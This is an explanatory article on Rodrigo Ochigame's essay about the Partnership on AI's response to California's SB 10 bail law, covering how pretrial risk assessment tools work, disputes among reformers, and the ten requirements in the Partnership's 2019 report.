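# Rodrigo Ochigame on the Partnership on AI, risk assessment tools and California's SB 10

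## What would SB 10 have done, and why did reformers oppose it?

Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate student researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued in a December 2019 Intercept essay, *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, that technology companies promoted talk of AI ethics to avoid legal restrictions on their products. The essay's main example is California's Senate Bill 10 (SB 10), a bail law that Governor Jerry Brown signed in August 2018. It would have had courts use statistical formulas in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame objects to how the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that five technology companies founded in 2016, responded to the bill.

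### Money bail and risk scores

After an arrest in California, release can depend on money bail, a sum that the arrested person must pay or pledge before leaving jail. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California put the state's median bail at $50,000 on its page on the *California Money Bail Reform Act of 2017*. Few people have that much in cash, so people usually turn to a bail agent, who posts the bail for a fee. The ACLU of San Diego & Imperial Counties explained in *California Senate Approves Bail Reform Legislation* that the fee is typically 10 percent, which would be $5,000 at the median, and that the agent keeps it even if prosecutors drop the charges.

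People who cannot afford bail stay in jail although no court has convicted them. In a letter to a state legislator, Human Rights Watch (2018) reported that pretrial detainees made up more than 60 percent of the prisoners in California's jails. A detained person waits at least 30 days for trial on a misdemeanor and 90 on a felony, so pleading guilty is often the faster way to get out. In six counties that the group studied, between 70 and 90 percent of defendants facing misdemeanor or lesser felony charges pleaded guilty and were released before their first possible trial date, though nobody knows how many of them were innocent.

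A risk assessment tool gives a court a basis other than money for deciding whether to release someone before trial. It uses a few facts about the arrested person; Courthouse News, in *Brown Signs End of Money Bail System in California*, listed the charge, prior convictions and any history of missing court. The tool compares these facts with records of earlier defendants and produces a score, which estimates how likely the person is to miss court or be rearrested if released. The estimate is based on the rate for a group, so if 20 in every 100 past defendants with a certain profile were rearrested, everyone who fits that profile gets the same score, however else they differ.

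Before a risk score can guide a decision, someone has to choose where "low" ends and "high" begins. Human Rights Watch, in an opinion article a week after the signing, called the size of each "bucket" a policy decision. Under SB 10, a panel of four scoring experts and three judicial officers, all appointed by the chief justice, would have made that choice.

### One arrest under SB 10

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 10* (2018) abolished money bail from 1 October 2019 and put a sequence of decisions in its place. Suppose police arrest someone for stealing a car, a felony without violence. (Had the charge been a misdemeanor, the person would most likely have gone home within 12 hours of booking, with no risk assessment at all. The exceptions include domestic violence, stalking and repeated drunk driving.)

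Because the charge is a felony, Pretrial Assessment Services assesses the person. Each county's court sets up this body from its own staff or by contract with a local public agency. KPBS, in *Breakthrough In Effort To End Cash Bail In California*, reported that most courts would probably use the county probation department. The staff run the risk assessment tool, look up the charge and the criminal history, including missed court dates in the past three years, and add anything else they can readily learn about the person's risk. They send their report to the court and the lawyers.

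They also classify the person as "low", "medium" or "high" risk, meaning a minimal, moderate or significant risk of missing court or committing a new crime. The statute defines each category by the whole investigation, "including the use of a validated risk assessment tool", so formally the score is one factor. It is hard to tell how much room that left for judgment. Under another section, the expert panel assigns the three levels to the tool's scores. The Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, explained the law in *Criminal Procedure* (2018), an invitation to comment on draft rules. It wrote that the score "will designate" a person's level, and in the next sentence that the level depends on the score and on other information from the investigation.

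A person's risk category determines what happens to them for roughly the first day after booking. The service must release an eligible low-risk person within 24 hours of booking, or 36 for good cause, on a written promise to return and without a judge's review. For medium-risk people, it follows a local rule written by the county's court. A high-risk person stays in jail until arraignment, the first court hearing on the charge. Neither the service nor a judge may release that person sooner, even in a county whose court reviews cases early.

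Many other facts also block release by the service, whatever the score, including a violent felony charge, a pending case, formal probation, or a violation of release conditions in the past five years. Defendants with low scores can therefore still be denied early release, whereas all those labeled "high risk" are detained for a while.

At arraignment, the default becomes release. The judge must release the car thief on the least restrictive nonmonetary conditions that will reasonably assure public safety and a return to court, unless the prosecutor files a motion for preventive detention, which means jail until the case ends, with no option of bail. Judges cannot start this process themselves, according to California Courts' *Summary of Release and Detention Process Under SB 10* (2018). The prosecutor needs one of five grounds. Four are fairly concrete: violence or a weapon, formal supervision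 after an earlier conviction, a pending felony case, or threats against a victim or witness. The fifth is a catch-all, "substantial reason to believe" that no nonmonetary condition would protect the public or bring the defendant back. If none of the first four applied to the car thief, the prosecutor would have to use the fifth, and a high risk score would be an obvious thing to cite.

If the defendant is in custody, the court must hold the hearing within three court days of the motion. The defendant has a lawyer, at public expense if necessary, and may testify. The judge may rely on "reliable hearsay", so witnesses need not appear in person. To order detention, the judge must find by clear and convincing evidence that no nonmonetary condition will reasonably assure public safety or the defendant's appearance in court. This standard is higher than "more likely than not" but lower than the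 "beyond reasonable doubt" of a criminal trial.

Under SB 10, the court would have presumed that no conditions of release could keep the public safe if there was probable cause to believe that the current crime was a violent felony. The defense would have had to rebut this presumption. The same presumption would have applied to a high-risk defendant with any one of the following: a conviction for a serious or violent felony in the past five years, a new crime while awaiting sentence for a violent one, threats against a victim or witness, or formal supervision at the time of arrest. A high-risk defendant charged with car theft would have faced no presumption if none of these applied. Human Rights Watch wrote in its letter that anyone labeled high-risk would face one. That overstates the law as enacted, but the letter dates from 14 August 2018, six days before the Assembly took up the final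 amendments.

### August 2018

Senator Robert Hertzberg introduced SB 10 in December 2016 with the ACLU of California among its sponsors. The first version set much tighter limits on whom a judge could detain than the final one. In a letter of June 2017, the Judicial Council complained that the bill allowed preventive detention only for people charged with a violent or serious crime. The council wanted judges to be able to hold defendants who scored in the highest risk levels "whatever their current charge", if no release conditions would be safe. That October, the chief justice's work group recommended replacing money bail with risk assessment and expanding "risk-based preventative detention". Hertzberg unveiled his amendments on 16 August 2018, and the council announced its support the same day, noting that the bill now incorporated the work group's recommendations.

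On the day of the amendments, the ACLU of California withdrew its sponsorship and went neutral. It praised the end of the bail industry but said the bill lacked data that outsiders could use to look for racial bias, support for independent pretrial agencies, and stronger due process. Four days later the ACLU opposed the bill outright, citing an "overly broad presumption of preventative detention" and the lack of any promise that substantially fewer people would be in jail. The Essie Justice Group, an organization of women with incarcerated loved ones that had endorsed the bill for two years, also withdrew its support, predicting "more incarceration, not less", according to Common Dreams' *Trailblazing California Law Abolishes Cash Bail* (2018). The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which developed one of the best-known risk assessment tools, welcomed the compulsory use of such tools but warned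 in a statement of 24 August 2018 that prosecutors and judges had so much latitude that unjust detention might follow.

The bill already provided for risk assessment tools before the August amendments, although Courthouse News reported that the amendments had added them. The council's 2017 letter discusses the criteria the earlier bill set for such a tool. So the ACLU had sponsored a bill that included risk scoring, and the reasons it gave publicly for withdrawing its support were that the bill allowed detention too broadly and had weak safeguards.

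Human Rights Watch went further and objected to risk scoring itself. It argued that arrest records partly reflect where police patrol and whom they stop, so a tool that learns from arrests will give higher scores to poor people and people of color. Scores also leave out context. In its later comments on the draft court rules, the group gave the example of a man who misses court because he is ill and comes in the next day, whom a tool might score the same as a man who has fled. The group also objected that SB 10 would let judges detain people directly, on a subjective standard, after a hearing without cross-examination. These same judges had long set bail that they knew defendants could not pay, a practice that a California appeals court condemned in 2018 in the *Humphrey* case.

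Human Rights Watch considered these complaints consistent, even though a formula can restrain a judge, because the judiciary would also control the cut-offs and could widen the "high risk" category whenever it wanted more people in jail. The group wanted detention only for people accused of serious crimes, and only after a prosecutor had used evidence about the individual to prove them dangerous or likely to flee. Better data would not have met this objection, because even an accurate profile would not be the individual evidence the group wanted.

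The forecast that SB 10 would "massively increase" detention is weaker than the rest of the argument against the bill. Human Rights Watch gave no estimate, and the result depended on cut-offs that no panel had yet set and on how often prosecutors would file motions. Its opinion article warned that courts could put 90 percent of defendants in the high-risk bucket "and thus in jail", but that leaves out the arraignment, where release was the default. The ACLU's more modest claim, that nothing in the bill guaranteed a substantial fall in detention, is easier to defend.

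Supporters thought SB 10's advantages over the existing system were reason enough to pass it. Brown had called cash bail biased toward the wealthy in his 1979 State of the State address, according to WHYY's *California becomes first state to end cash bail after 40-year fight*, and said at the signing that rich and poor would now be "treated fairly". Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye called money bail "outdated, unsafe, and unfair" in a statement that the Davis Vanguard printed in *Governor Brown Signs Landmark Legislation to End Cash Bail*. Safety was a serious part of the case, because under money bail a dangerous defendant with savings can go free while a harmless one without savings stays in jail. Hertzberg told a radio interviewer that judges would consider flight risk and public safety instead of a defendant's wealth. He also promised further legislation on racial bias in the tools.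 Some of the original coalition stayed with him, including the Western Center on Law and Poverty, whose Jessica Bartholow called the bill a "game changer".

The Senate gave SB 10 its final approval on 21 August by 26 votes to 12, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *California Moves to End Cash Bail* (2018), and Brown signed it a week later. The California State Association of Counties (CSAC) told its members in *Governor Signs Legislation Reforming Bill System* (2018) to expect clean-up legislation because the bill had moved so fast.

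### The draft rules and the referendum

SB 10 left much of the detail to the Judicial Council, which had to write rules on how courts should use scores, what counts as validating a tool, and how to identify and mitigate "any implicit bias" in the tools. The council's criminal law committee began with two rules it considered urgent and asked for public comments by 14 December 2018. The Partnership's staff began drafting a statement for this consultation that November.

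Under draft rule 4.10, judges and the assessment service "must give significant weight to the risk assessment score". SB 10 itself uses the phrase "significant weight" for the service's recommendations and assessment as a whole, so the committee had shifted the emphasis from the investigation toward the score. The draft rule also described the score as "not determinative" and required judges to keep in mind that it rests on group data and cannot predict what one person will do. Judges also had to consider whether the tool's maker keeps its workings secret, whether research has raised concerns that the tool classifies people unfairly by race or income, and whether it has been validated on a relevant population.

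The bill also prohibited using the score as the "sole basis" for detaining or releasing a person, except where the statute required it. The committee cited two exceptions: the service's release of low-risk people, and the ban on a judge releasing a high-risk person before arraignment. The high-risk label did the most harm to defendants through that ban. By listing the ban as an exception to a rule about scores, the committee also treated the high-risk category as if the score alone could determine it.

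In its *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*, Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and justice, called the pairing of "significant weight" with "not determinative" confusing and expected courts to apply the scores inconsistently. Human Rights Watch pointed out that in some places that already used the tools, judges often overrode recommendations to release and consistently followed recommendations to detain. It asked the council to forbid secret tools. It also objected that the service would investigate before a poor defendant had a lawyer, so most of the information would come from police, prosecutors and alleged victims.

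Draft rule 4.40 covered the medium-risk group. Counties could add their own grounds for holding these people until arraignment, but could not exclude "all or nearly all" of them from release, or exclude anyone solely for being homeless or mentally ill. Each court would check every year whether its rule affected some racial groups more harshly. Human Rights Watch liked the insistence on individual circumstances but objected that courts had no duty to fix any disparity they found.

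The council never adopted either rule. SB 10 would have ended the bail industry's trade, and the industry had attacked the bill as "the Mass Incarceration Act of 2018", language close to the reformers' own. After the signing, People's World reported that an industry coalition was starting a campaign for a referendum. The secretary of state certified the measure for the November 2020 ballot on 16 January 2019. Certification suspended the law until the vote, and the Judicial Council stopped work on implementing it, including the court rules, according to a notice reproduced on LittleSis, a database of political and business ties.

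## What does Ochigame say happened inside the Partnership on AI?

The Judicial Council's request for comments on its draft rules led to the quarrel at the center of Ochigame's essay. The Partnership's staff wanted to respond with a joint statement from its members, which included the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame belonged to an AI ethics research group there under the lab's director, Joichi Ito, and left in August 2019, when Ito apologized for taking money from Jeffrey Epstein.

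### Three kinds of regulation

In The Intercept, Ochigame distinguishes three ways the law can treat a technology. It can leave companies to follow voluntary principles. It can impose moderate rules that require technical adjustments, such as tests for bias, without reducing profits much. Or it can severely restrict or ban the technology.

Ochigame expects industry to support voluntary principles or moderate rules, because a ban destroys a market while a bias test only adds a cost. Large firms may even prefer moderate rules to none, since they can pay for specialized compliance teams more easily than smaller rivals can. In 2019, for example, San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed bans on facial recognition, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws with bias tests, most notably in Washington state.

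Ochigame argues that talk of "ethical AI" makes adjusting the technology look like the responsible choice and takes attention away from prohibiting it. The argument rests partly on timing. In 2018, the press revealed Google's work on a Pentagon computer vision contract and Amazon's sale of facial recognition to police. That same year, Microsoft published ethical principles, and Facebook and IBM announced tools to search for bias.

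Ochigame also describes the role of money. Ito helped run a $27 million fund for AI ethics based at MIT and Harvard, whose first director had led Google's public policy work on AI. The fund sponsored a prominent academic conference on fairness in algorithms, as did Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Ochigame also recounts an interview with Cynthia Dwork, lead author of an early paper on algorithmic fairness. Dwork had long worried about discriminatory advertising, but recalled that managers at Microsoft encouraged the research because an advertising service "free of regulatory problems" would be good for business. Ochigame accepts that Dwork's intentions were honest. The thesis depends only on companies funding and publicizing the research that suits them, which they can do even when the researchers are sincere.

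All of this gives the companies a motive, but it does not show what they did in any particular policy dispute. Ochigame turns to SB 10 for an example.

### November 2018 to January 2019

In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to the statement, writing that "there is room to impact this legislation". Ochigame contrasts this with the Partnership's description of itself as "not a lobbying organization", and with its executive director's testimony to a House committee that April that it was merely a resource for policymakers. The contrast is weaker than it looks because SB 10 was already law. The statement could affect only the council's rules for carrying it out, and anyone could comment on those. Ochigame grants that such work may not legally count as lobbying, but the staff's email does show that they hoped to shape policy.

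In December Ochigame and three colleagues at the lab objected. Their research had led them to oppose risk assessment tools altogether and to reject the adjustments meant to make them fair. One colleague wrote to Ito and others that the draft seemed to "validate" the tools by presenting their flaws as a technical problem that better data could solve. Another called it weak and warned of "the risk of legitimation via these industry led regulatory efforts". A third wrote that the Partnership's association with MIT, the ACLU and other nonprofits legitimated it, although none of them had "any power" there.

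The four urged Ito to quit the Partnership. Ochigame wanted the academic and nonprofit members to leave, say so publicly and "form a counter alliance". A colleague suggested that the lab give the money it spent supporting the Partnership to groups doing more substantial work on prediction in criminal justice. The four thought Ito was free to leave because the ethics fund's money came from a foundation and individual donors, although one donor, Reid Hoffman, sat on Microsoft's board.

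Ito shared at least some of their concern. David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma and a member of MIT's governing board, had just proposed to him that search and social media companies regulate themselves through a body like the one that oversees American securities firms. Ito replied that civil society was poorly represented in industry groups. He wrote of the Partnership that "they water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that "don't seem to work well", and gave pretrial risk scores as the example.

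This email is the best piece of evidence in the essay, because Ito wrote it at the time, to someone he regarded as a potential funder, and it reflected badly on an organization his own lab had joined. But "don't seem to work well" is a complaint about performance, which a better tool might fix, while Ochigame and the three colleagues thought a better tool would not solve the problem.

In January 2019 Ochigame joined Ito at a meeting with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and founding co-chair of the Partnership. By Ochigame's account, Ito and Suleyman discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing", and both claimed that they had started with nobler intentions. Ochigame quotes only a message that Ito sent beforehand. In it, Ito wrote that Suleyman had wanted something "much more substantive" and that the Partnership was "just taking the trajectory that these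 things take". The message supports Ochigame's account of Ito's opinion, but readers have only Ochigame's memory of the conversation as evidence of Suleyman's.

The Media Lab stayed in the Partnership. Ochigame says it stayed because the ties between companies and universities were too convenient to break, and because Ito's friendly criticism of rich executives helped him do business with them.

### The argument about legitimation

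Ochigame argues that records of arrests, convictions or imprisonment are poor proxies for what people do, so correcting for bias cannot fix the tools. Ochigame objects that the statement implies otherwise by listing corrections, and that the names of universities and civil rights groups make the implication credible.

Arrest data can make people from one neighborhood look riskier than equally risky people from another. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people released in each of two neighborhoods commit a new crime, and that police catch half of the offenders in the first neighborhood and a quarter in the second. The records will show 10 rearrests per 100 people in the first and 5 in the second, so a tool that fits the records perfectly will rate people from the first neighborhood as twice as risky. More records of the same kind will not correct the error, because they do not show how many crimes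 the police missed.

This is a strong argument about predictions of crime. It is weaker for missed court dates, which courts observe directly.

It is more doubtful that a list of corrections amounts to an endorsement. According to Ochigame, the Partnership's statement set out "minimum requirements for responsible deployment", under headings that included sampling bias, the choice of what to predict, user training, transparency, and evaluation after deployment. The phrase suggests that responsible deployment is possible, but requirements can be so strict that no existing tool meets them, and then the list is a reason to stop using the tools. The problem with arrest data falls under the choice of what to predict, so the staff had not simply missed it.

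Critics of the tools had also written conditions for their use. In comments to the Judicial Council dated 14 December 2018, which the AI Now Institute (2018) and Upturn both published, a coalition cited a civil rights statement that an instrument, "if in use", must never recommend detention. The coalition also told the council that nobody could responsibly use the scores of current tools to justify detention. AI Now signed these comments, although Ochigame's essay lists it among the institutes that took money from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind. So taking industry money or setting conditions for use is not enough to show that a group has softened its criticism of the tools.

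Human Rights Watch (2017) had raised the same worry as Ochigame about another such list, a set of principles for bail reform. One principle warned that risk assessment tools tend to worsen racial disparities and called for ways to limit the harm. One proposal was to calibrate the tools for the disproportionate arrest of people of color. Human Rights Watch thought this a laudable goal but "unlikely to actually occur", and said the recommendations offered "no realistic constraints". The danger is that a court or county adopts the tool and ignores the conditions.

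Whether the Partnership's work had a legitimating effect depends partly on how readers interpreted it. Its staff published a full report on the tools in April 2019, and press accounts of the report's message differed. Fortune's *Law Enforcement Shouldn't Rely Entirely on A.I. to Decide Whether to Detain* (2019) summarized the message as AI "can be a useful tool" but has significant limits, which is roughly the impression Ochigame feared. Legal Futures' *AI tools "too biased" for sentencing decisions* read the report as a warning against the tools, and quoted its finding that an overwhelming majority of those consulted thought current tools were "not ready for decisions to incarcerate human beings".

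The ACLU of California had opposed SB 10 since August 2018, so it was odd for advice on implementing the bill to come from a body affiliated with the ACLU. The Partnership on AI tried to address this in its press release for the report by warning against attributing the text to any specific member and noting that many civil society partners had taken a clear public stance of their own. Such a disclaimer protects members from being misquoted, but it does less to correct the general impression that a body with the ACLU and MIT as members must have listened to the critics.

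### The grassroots coalition

Ochigame compares the statement with the position of a coalition fighting jail expansion. Its members included Black Lives Matter, the Immigrant Youth Coalition and Critical Resistance, a group that wants to abolish prisons. The coalition held that no risk assessment tool can account for bias while policing is unequal, and that these tools create a "feedback-loop" in which racial profiling leads to detention and conviction, which then feed into later scores.

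The essay does not name the coalition, but the description fits JusticeLA, which formed to fight a $3.5 billion jail plan in Los Angeles County. Our Weekly (2018) listed Critical Resistance's Los Angeles chapter, the Immigrant Youth Coalition and a co-founder of Black Lives Matter among JusticeLA's founders. In an April 2018 report on the county's bail plans, JusticeLA dismissed algorithmic tools and electronic monitoring as "pseudo reforms" and called them an extension of money bail. At that point it said only that SB 10 "may fail" to protect people from harmful tools.

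By 2020 JusticeLA opposed the law outright. Its statement on the referendum, Human Rights Watch's *Coalition Opposes California Proposition 25* (2020), rejected any use of the tools. JusticeLA wanted to limit pretrial jail to people accused of the most serious crimes whom a court had found, after a full hearing, to be a known threat to another person. It also wanted community organizations, not law enforcement, to support people after release.

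This program differs widely from the Partnership's, and only part of the difference concerns algorithms. JusticeLA asked whom the state may jail and who should get the money that now goes to jails and probation departments. A group of AI researchers could have rejected every risk assessment tool on the market without taking a view on either question. Ochigame is right that the two positions differed, but that alone does not show that companies caused the difference.

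### A concession that cost little

After the criticism, the staff added a sentence to the final version. They wrote that many experts believe a score alone can never justify detaining someone without an individualized hearing, where a judge weighs evidence about that particular person. Ochigame calls this a "meek concession". It was meek because the staff attributed the view to "many experts" without adopting it, but the view still went against SB 10's automatic detention of high-risk people before arraignment.

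Ochigame adds that the concession was easy to make because none of the major firms in the Partnership sold pretrial tools. The market was small, and the technology was controversial. By contrast, all five founding companies had business in facial recognition.

This point explains why the companies would not resist the new sentence, but it also removes the obvious motive for defending the tools. If Microsoft and Google had nothing to sell to bail courts, they could have backed a ban without losing business and looked principled. Self-interest would then be a motive only if they feared the precedent, because if experts agree that some algorithms are beyond repair, legislators might say the same of facial recognition. That is plausible and fits the three kinds of regulation, but Ochigame quotes no email in which anyone from a member company makes that argument or asks for any change to the statement.

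The Partnership's choice of subject can also be read in two ways. Alice Xiang, a researcher there, said in VentureBeat's *Partnership on AI* that the focus on pretrial risk assessment was a conscious decision. The article noted that bias at the technology giants and their sales of facial recognition had been attracting more headlines. A suspicious reader will conclude that the Partnership picked a field where its funders had nothing to lose, but the choice also spared it a conflict of interest. On balance, the funders' lack of sales in this field weakens the claim that they were protecting a product, though it is consistent with the broader claim that they preferred a particular style of regulation.

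### The evidence and the replies

Ochigame was a participant who had access to the emails and quotes them at some length. In July 2019, while Ochigame was still at the lab, Barabas, Dinakar and Doyle published *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* on the lab's own site, announcing an open statement against the tools by 27 researchers. This shows that the views recorded in the emails were not invented later. The lab hosted the announcement while it belonged to the Partnership, which also suggests that membership did not silence its staff.

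The colleagues in the correspondence are anonymous, and Ochigame chose the extracts. The essay reproduces only a list of headings from the statement and one added sentence, so readers cannot check how much the draft changed. Ito and Suleyman did not respond to requests for comment, and the essay gives no response from the Partnership. Ochigame discloses having volunteered with Critical Resistance, one of the groups whose position the essay uses to judge the statement. The essay also notes that Pierre Omidyar, a major donor to Ito's fund, finances The Intercept.

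*Economies of Virtue* (Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2022), a collection of critical writing on AI ethics, reprinted the essay. The only substantive addition is a funding disclosure, in which Ochigame reports writing the piece on an MIT doctoral fellowship and a fellowship from the Jain Family Institute, and declining payment from The Intercept. The reprint has no postscript or reply to critics.

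Neither the Partnership's staff nor the Media Lab appears to have published a direct reply. The nearest thing is on the homepage of Peter Eckersley, then the Partnership's research director, who gives a short account of the 2019 report. The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* grew out of the work on SB 10 and drew on some 30 to 40 member organizations. Eckersley writes that the group found "numerous grave problems" with existing tools. He says its members could not agree on whether using such tools would ever be appropriate, but did agree on the requirements any tool would have to meet.

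If the earlier statement came about the same way, that would explain much of what Ochigame saw, even if no company intervened. People who want to ban the tools and people who want to fix them can both sign a list of minimum requirements, but only the first group can sign a call for a ban. A body that publishes what its members agree on will therefore publish the list. Ito's complaint about watering down would then be accurate, and quitting would have been reasonable for anyone who thought the tools couldn't be fixed.

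## What did the Partnership's 2019 report recommend?

The Partnership on AI published the report on 26 April 2019, after its staff had widened the work from SB 10 to the whole country. Most of the report covers the requirements that Eckersley mentions, of which there are ten. The Partnership called them "largely unfulfilled" and told jurisdictions to address them before any further use of risk assessment tools.

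### How the Partnership wrote it

Of the Partnership's more than 80 member organizations, 30 to 40 suggested changes to the report or wrote parts of it, and the staff did the rest. The report does not bind any member. Alice Xiang declined to tell VentureBeat which organizations had contributed, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from companies and how much from their critics. The report is based on consultations with members and published research, and the Partnership did not test any tools for it. It criticizes most toolmakers for disclosing too little for anyone to check a tool against all ten requirements.

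The contributors largely agreed that current tools were not ready to be used to detain people without an individualized hearing, but they did not agree on whether a better tool ever could be. According to VentureBeat, some members believed that nobody can remove historical bias from the data, while others believed that an algorithm can do better than biased judges.

Some members objected on principle as well as on technical grounds. A risk score applies to one person a pattern found in other people, and the report raised the question of whether a court may jail anyone on that basis. It called for courts to debate this "as a first-order principle" but did not give an answer, though Human Rights Watch had already answered no.

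### The tools themselves

The Partnership's first requirement is that the data must measure what the tool is meant to predict. Records of arrests and convictions do not measure crime, which is also Ochigame's objection to the tools.

The gap between crimes and arrests varies with the crime. Banks report nearly every robbery, so those records are close to complete. But police arrest Black Americans for marijuana possession far more often than white Americans, even though the two groups use the drug at similar rates.

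The Partnership proposed using a second source to reweight the records. The National Crime Victimization Survey, for example, asks people about crimes they have suffered, including those they never reported. If a group makes up a larger share of arrests than of the offenders whom victims describe, a statistician can give each of its arrests less weight. This method works only when a victim saw the offender. For an offense like drug possession, the statistician would need surveys that ask people about their own crimes.

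Reweighting is easy to do badly, so the Partnership also asked for an accepted way to check that it had worked. It knew of no tool built this way, and some of its experts opposed risk assessment tools because they doubted that anyone could collect enough data. The Partnership acknowledged research by Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp suggesting that, for some crimes in some places, arrest rates match survey estimates across demographic groups. In those cases the correction would be small, but the Partnership still wanted toolmakers to make it openly.

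Courts usually don't know why people missed their court dates, a related flaw in the data that Human Rights Watch had also pointed out. The Partnership wanted courts to record the reasons, because someone who never meant to flee may need only a reminder or a ride to court.

Requirement 2 is that toolmakers measure and reduce bias in the statistical model, which can be biased even when every record is accurate. The report illustrates this with car insurance. Driving to parties makes people drive at night more often and also makes them more likely to crash. An insurer that records only night driving will therefore overcharge people who work night shifts. Leaving race out of a risk assessment tool fails to prevent bias for a similar reason. The questionnaire that comes with COMPAS, a commercial tool, asks how many of a person's friends have been arrested, and the answers partly stand in for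 race.

How to correct a model depends on what counts as fair. One test is an equal false positive rate, which means that among people who would not be rearrested, the tool should mark the same share as high risk in every group. Another is calibration within groups, which means that a given score carries the same chance of rearrest in every group. An invented example shows how the two tests conflict. In each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those marked high risk are rearrested, as are 20% of the rest.

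| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested overall | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Marked high risk | 500 | 250 |
| Rearrested among those marked | 300 of 500 (60%) | 150 of 250 (60%) |
| Rearrested among the rest | 100 of 500 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |
| Not rearrested overall | 600 | 700 |
| Marked high risk but not rearrested | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |

The tool is calibrated in both groups, since "high risk" means a 60% chance of rearrest in each. Yet a person in group A who would not have been rearrested is more than twice as likely to be labeled high risk as a similar person in group B. This happens because, with the rates fixed at 60% and 20%, the tool has to label 500 people high risk in group A to account for its 400 rearrests, but only 250 in group B.

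Removing the label from 286 of the 500 labeled people in group A, chosen at random, would equalize the false positive rates. Of the 214 still labeled, about 86 would not be rearrested, which is 14% of the 600 people in group A who would not be rearrested. But about 35% of the unlabeled people in group A would then be rearrested, against 20% in group B, so the absence of a label would mean something different in each group.

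The Partnership accepted that a tool generally cannot pass both tests on criminal justice data. It advised jurisdictions to avoid tools that do extremely badly on either test, and to compare the results of several corrections. Another method maps the causes behind each prediction and removes only the links to race that someone judges unfair, though people may disagree about which links are unfair.

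The example also shows why Requirement 1 matters more. The 40% and 30% are rearrest rates. If the two groups commit crimes equally often but police catch more offenders in group A, neither fairness test will detect the difference in policing, because both use rearrest to measure who reoffended.

Under Requirement 3, a tool must score each risk separately. Many pretrial tools combine the chance of missing court with the chance of rearrest, although these have different causes and call for different responses. Needing childcare makes a person more likely to miss a hearing but does little to predict whether they will commit a crime.

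### The people who use the scores

Requirement 4 is that users be able to understand the predictions. A judge who sees a five-point scale may assume that each point covers a fifth of the range, so that level five means a risk of 80 to 100 percent. The Partnership cited a study of the PTRA, a federal pretrial tool, in which only 35 percent of defendants at the top level failed to appear or were rearrested before trial. Taken separately, the chance of missing court and the chance of rearrest were, at every level, within the range such a judge would expect for level one. In Colorado's tool, 51 percent of people in the riskiest category came to court.

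Requirement 5 says that tools must also report the uncertainty of their predictions. A risk estimate of 60 percent is much less informative if the plausible range is 30 to 90 percent than if it is 55 to 65 percent. Toolmakers can estimate part of this uncertainty by rebuilding the model many times on resampled data and measuring how much the prediction changes. This method cannot detect an error that affects all the data, such as bias in arrests.

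Requirement 6 is training for judges, lawyers and the staff who enter the data. The Partnership worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It doubted that written warnings would help much, since judges who see the same warning on every file may stop reading it. Even a well-made tool will change little if judges ignore its scores. The Partnership also cited evidence that some people trust the scores too little, including a former prosecutor who "didn't put much stock" in them.

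### Thresholds and oversight

Requirement 7 concerns the cut-offs between "low", "medium" and "high" risk, and the Partnership used SB 10's panel as its example. A tool can estimate that a person has a 35 percent chance of missing court or being rearrested, but it cannot determine whether that is enough to put someone in jail. If California had drawn the line for "high" at the top level of the federal tool, about 65 of every 100 people rated "high" would have come to court without a new arrest.

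The Partnership wanted policymakers, court leaders and the public to set the thresholds, not toolmakers alone. They would have to weigh the danger to others against the harm that jail does to defendants and their families. If the goal is to jail fewer people, the Partnership wrote, the thresholds should put fewer people in the higher risk categories. It also wanted whoever sets the thresholds to revisit them as crime rates change. Human Rights Watch had made much the same point about SB 10, but it concluded that judges would abuse the power, while the Partnership tried to explain how officials should use it.

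Nobody knew how any particular threshold would affect detention in California. Some of the Partnership's members tried to work out the effects of SB 10 but found too little data on who was in jail before trial. They also found no studies of how the definitions of the three risk levels would change the number of people held. This lack of evidence undercuts confident forecasts on both sides, including the claim that SB 10 would massively increase detention.

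The remaining requirements would let outsiders check the tools. Under Requirement 8, governments must not use a tool whose maker keeps its workings secret, and researchers must be able to study the data behind the tool. The Partnership pointed out that much recent research on fairness was possible because the news organization ProPublica had published a single dataset on COMPAS, which it got through public records requests.

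Requirement 9 calls for a permanent record of how the tool scored each defendant, so that the defense can challenge errors. The record would also help expose "criteria tinkering", in which clerks alter the inputs to get the score they think a person deserves. Under Requirement 10, each jurisdiction must publish regular independent audits. The Partnership wanted public defenders, prosecutors and formerly incarcerated people on the body that oversees the audits.

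### What should a tool be better than?

People who argue about risk assessment tools often compare them with different things. The Partnership distinguished four baselines:

- **Baseline A:** Is the tool absolutely fair?
- **Baseline B:** Is it as fair as the available data allow?
- **Baseline C:** Is it better than current practice, including human judges?
- **Baseline D:** Is it better than other possible reforms?

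The Partnership's report said no institution could achieve absolute fairness. It described Baselines A and B as useful for research but inconclusive for policy, because people can defend incompatible definitions of fairness.

Supporters of SB 10 usually relied on Baseline C, comparing the bill with money bail. A tool can pass that test and still be a poor choice if something else would work better. For instance, courts could send reminders, or police could issue citations to people accused of minor crimes instead of jailing them. In every conversation the Partnership convened, participants widely regarded Baseline D as the more appropriate standard, and the Partnership urges legislatures and courts to apply it whenever they can. A footnote in the report quotes at length Human Rights Watch's plan for reform without risk scores.

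The Partnership allowed Baseline C where a legislature has already required a tool and the people buying it have no say. California's courts were in that position. SB 10 required the Judicial Council to write rules for the tools but gave it no power to reject the tools, so it made sense to send the council a list of requirements. The Legislature did have a choice, and in the Partnership's view it should have compared the tools with other reforms before passing the bill.

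### The recommendation and the essay's quotations

The Partnership on AI's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), gives policymakers the choice to "avoid using risk assessments altogether for decisions to incarcerate" or to work out standards that would address the ten requirements.

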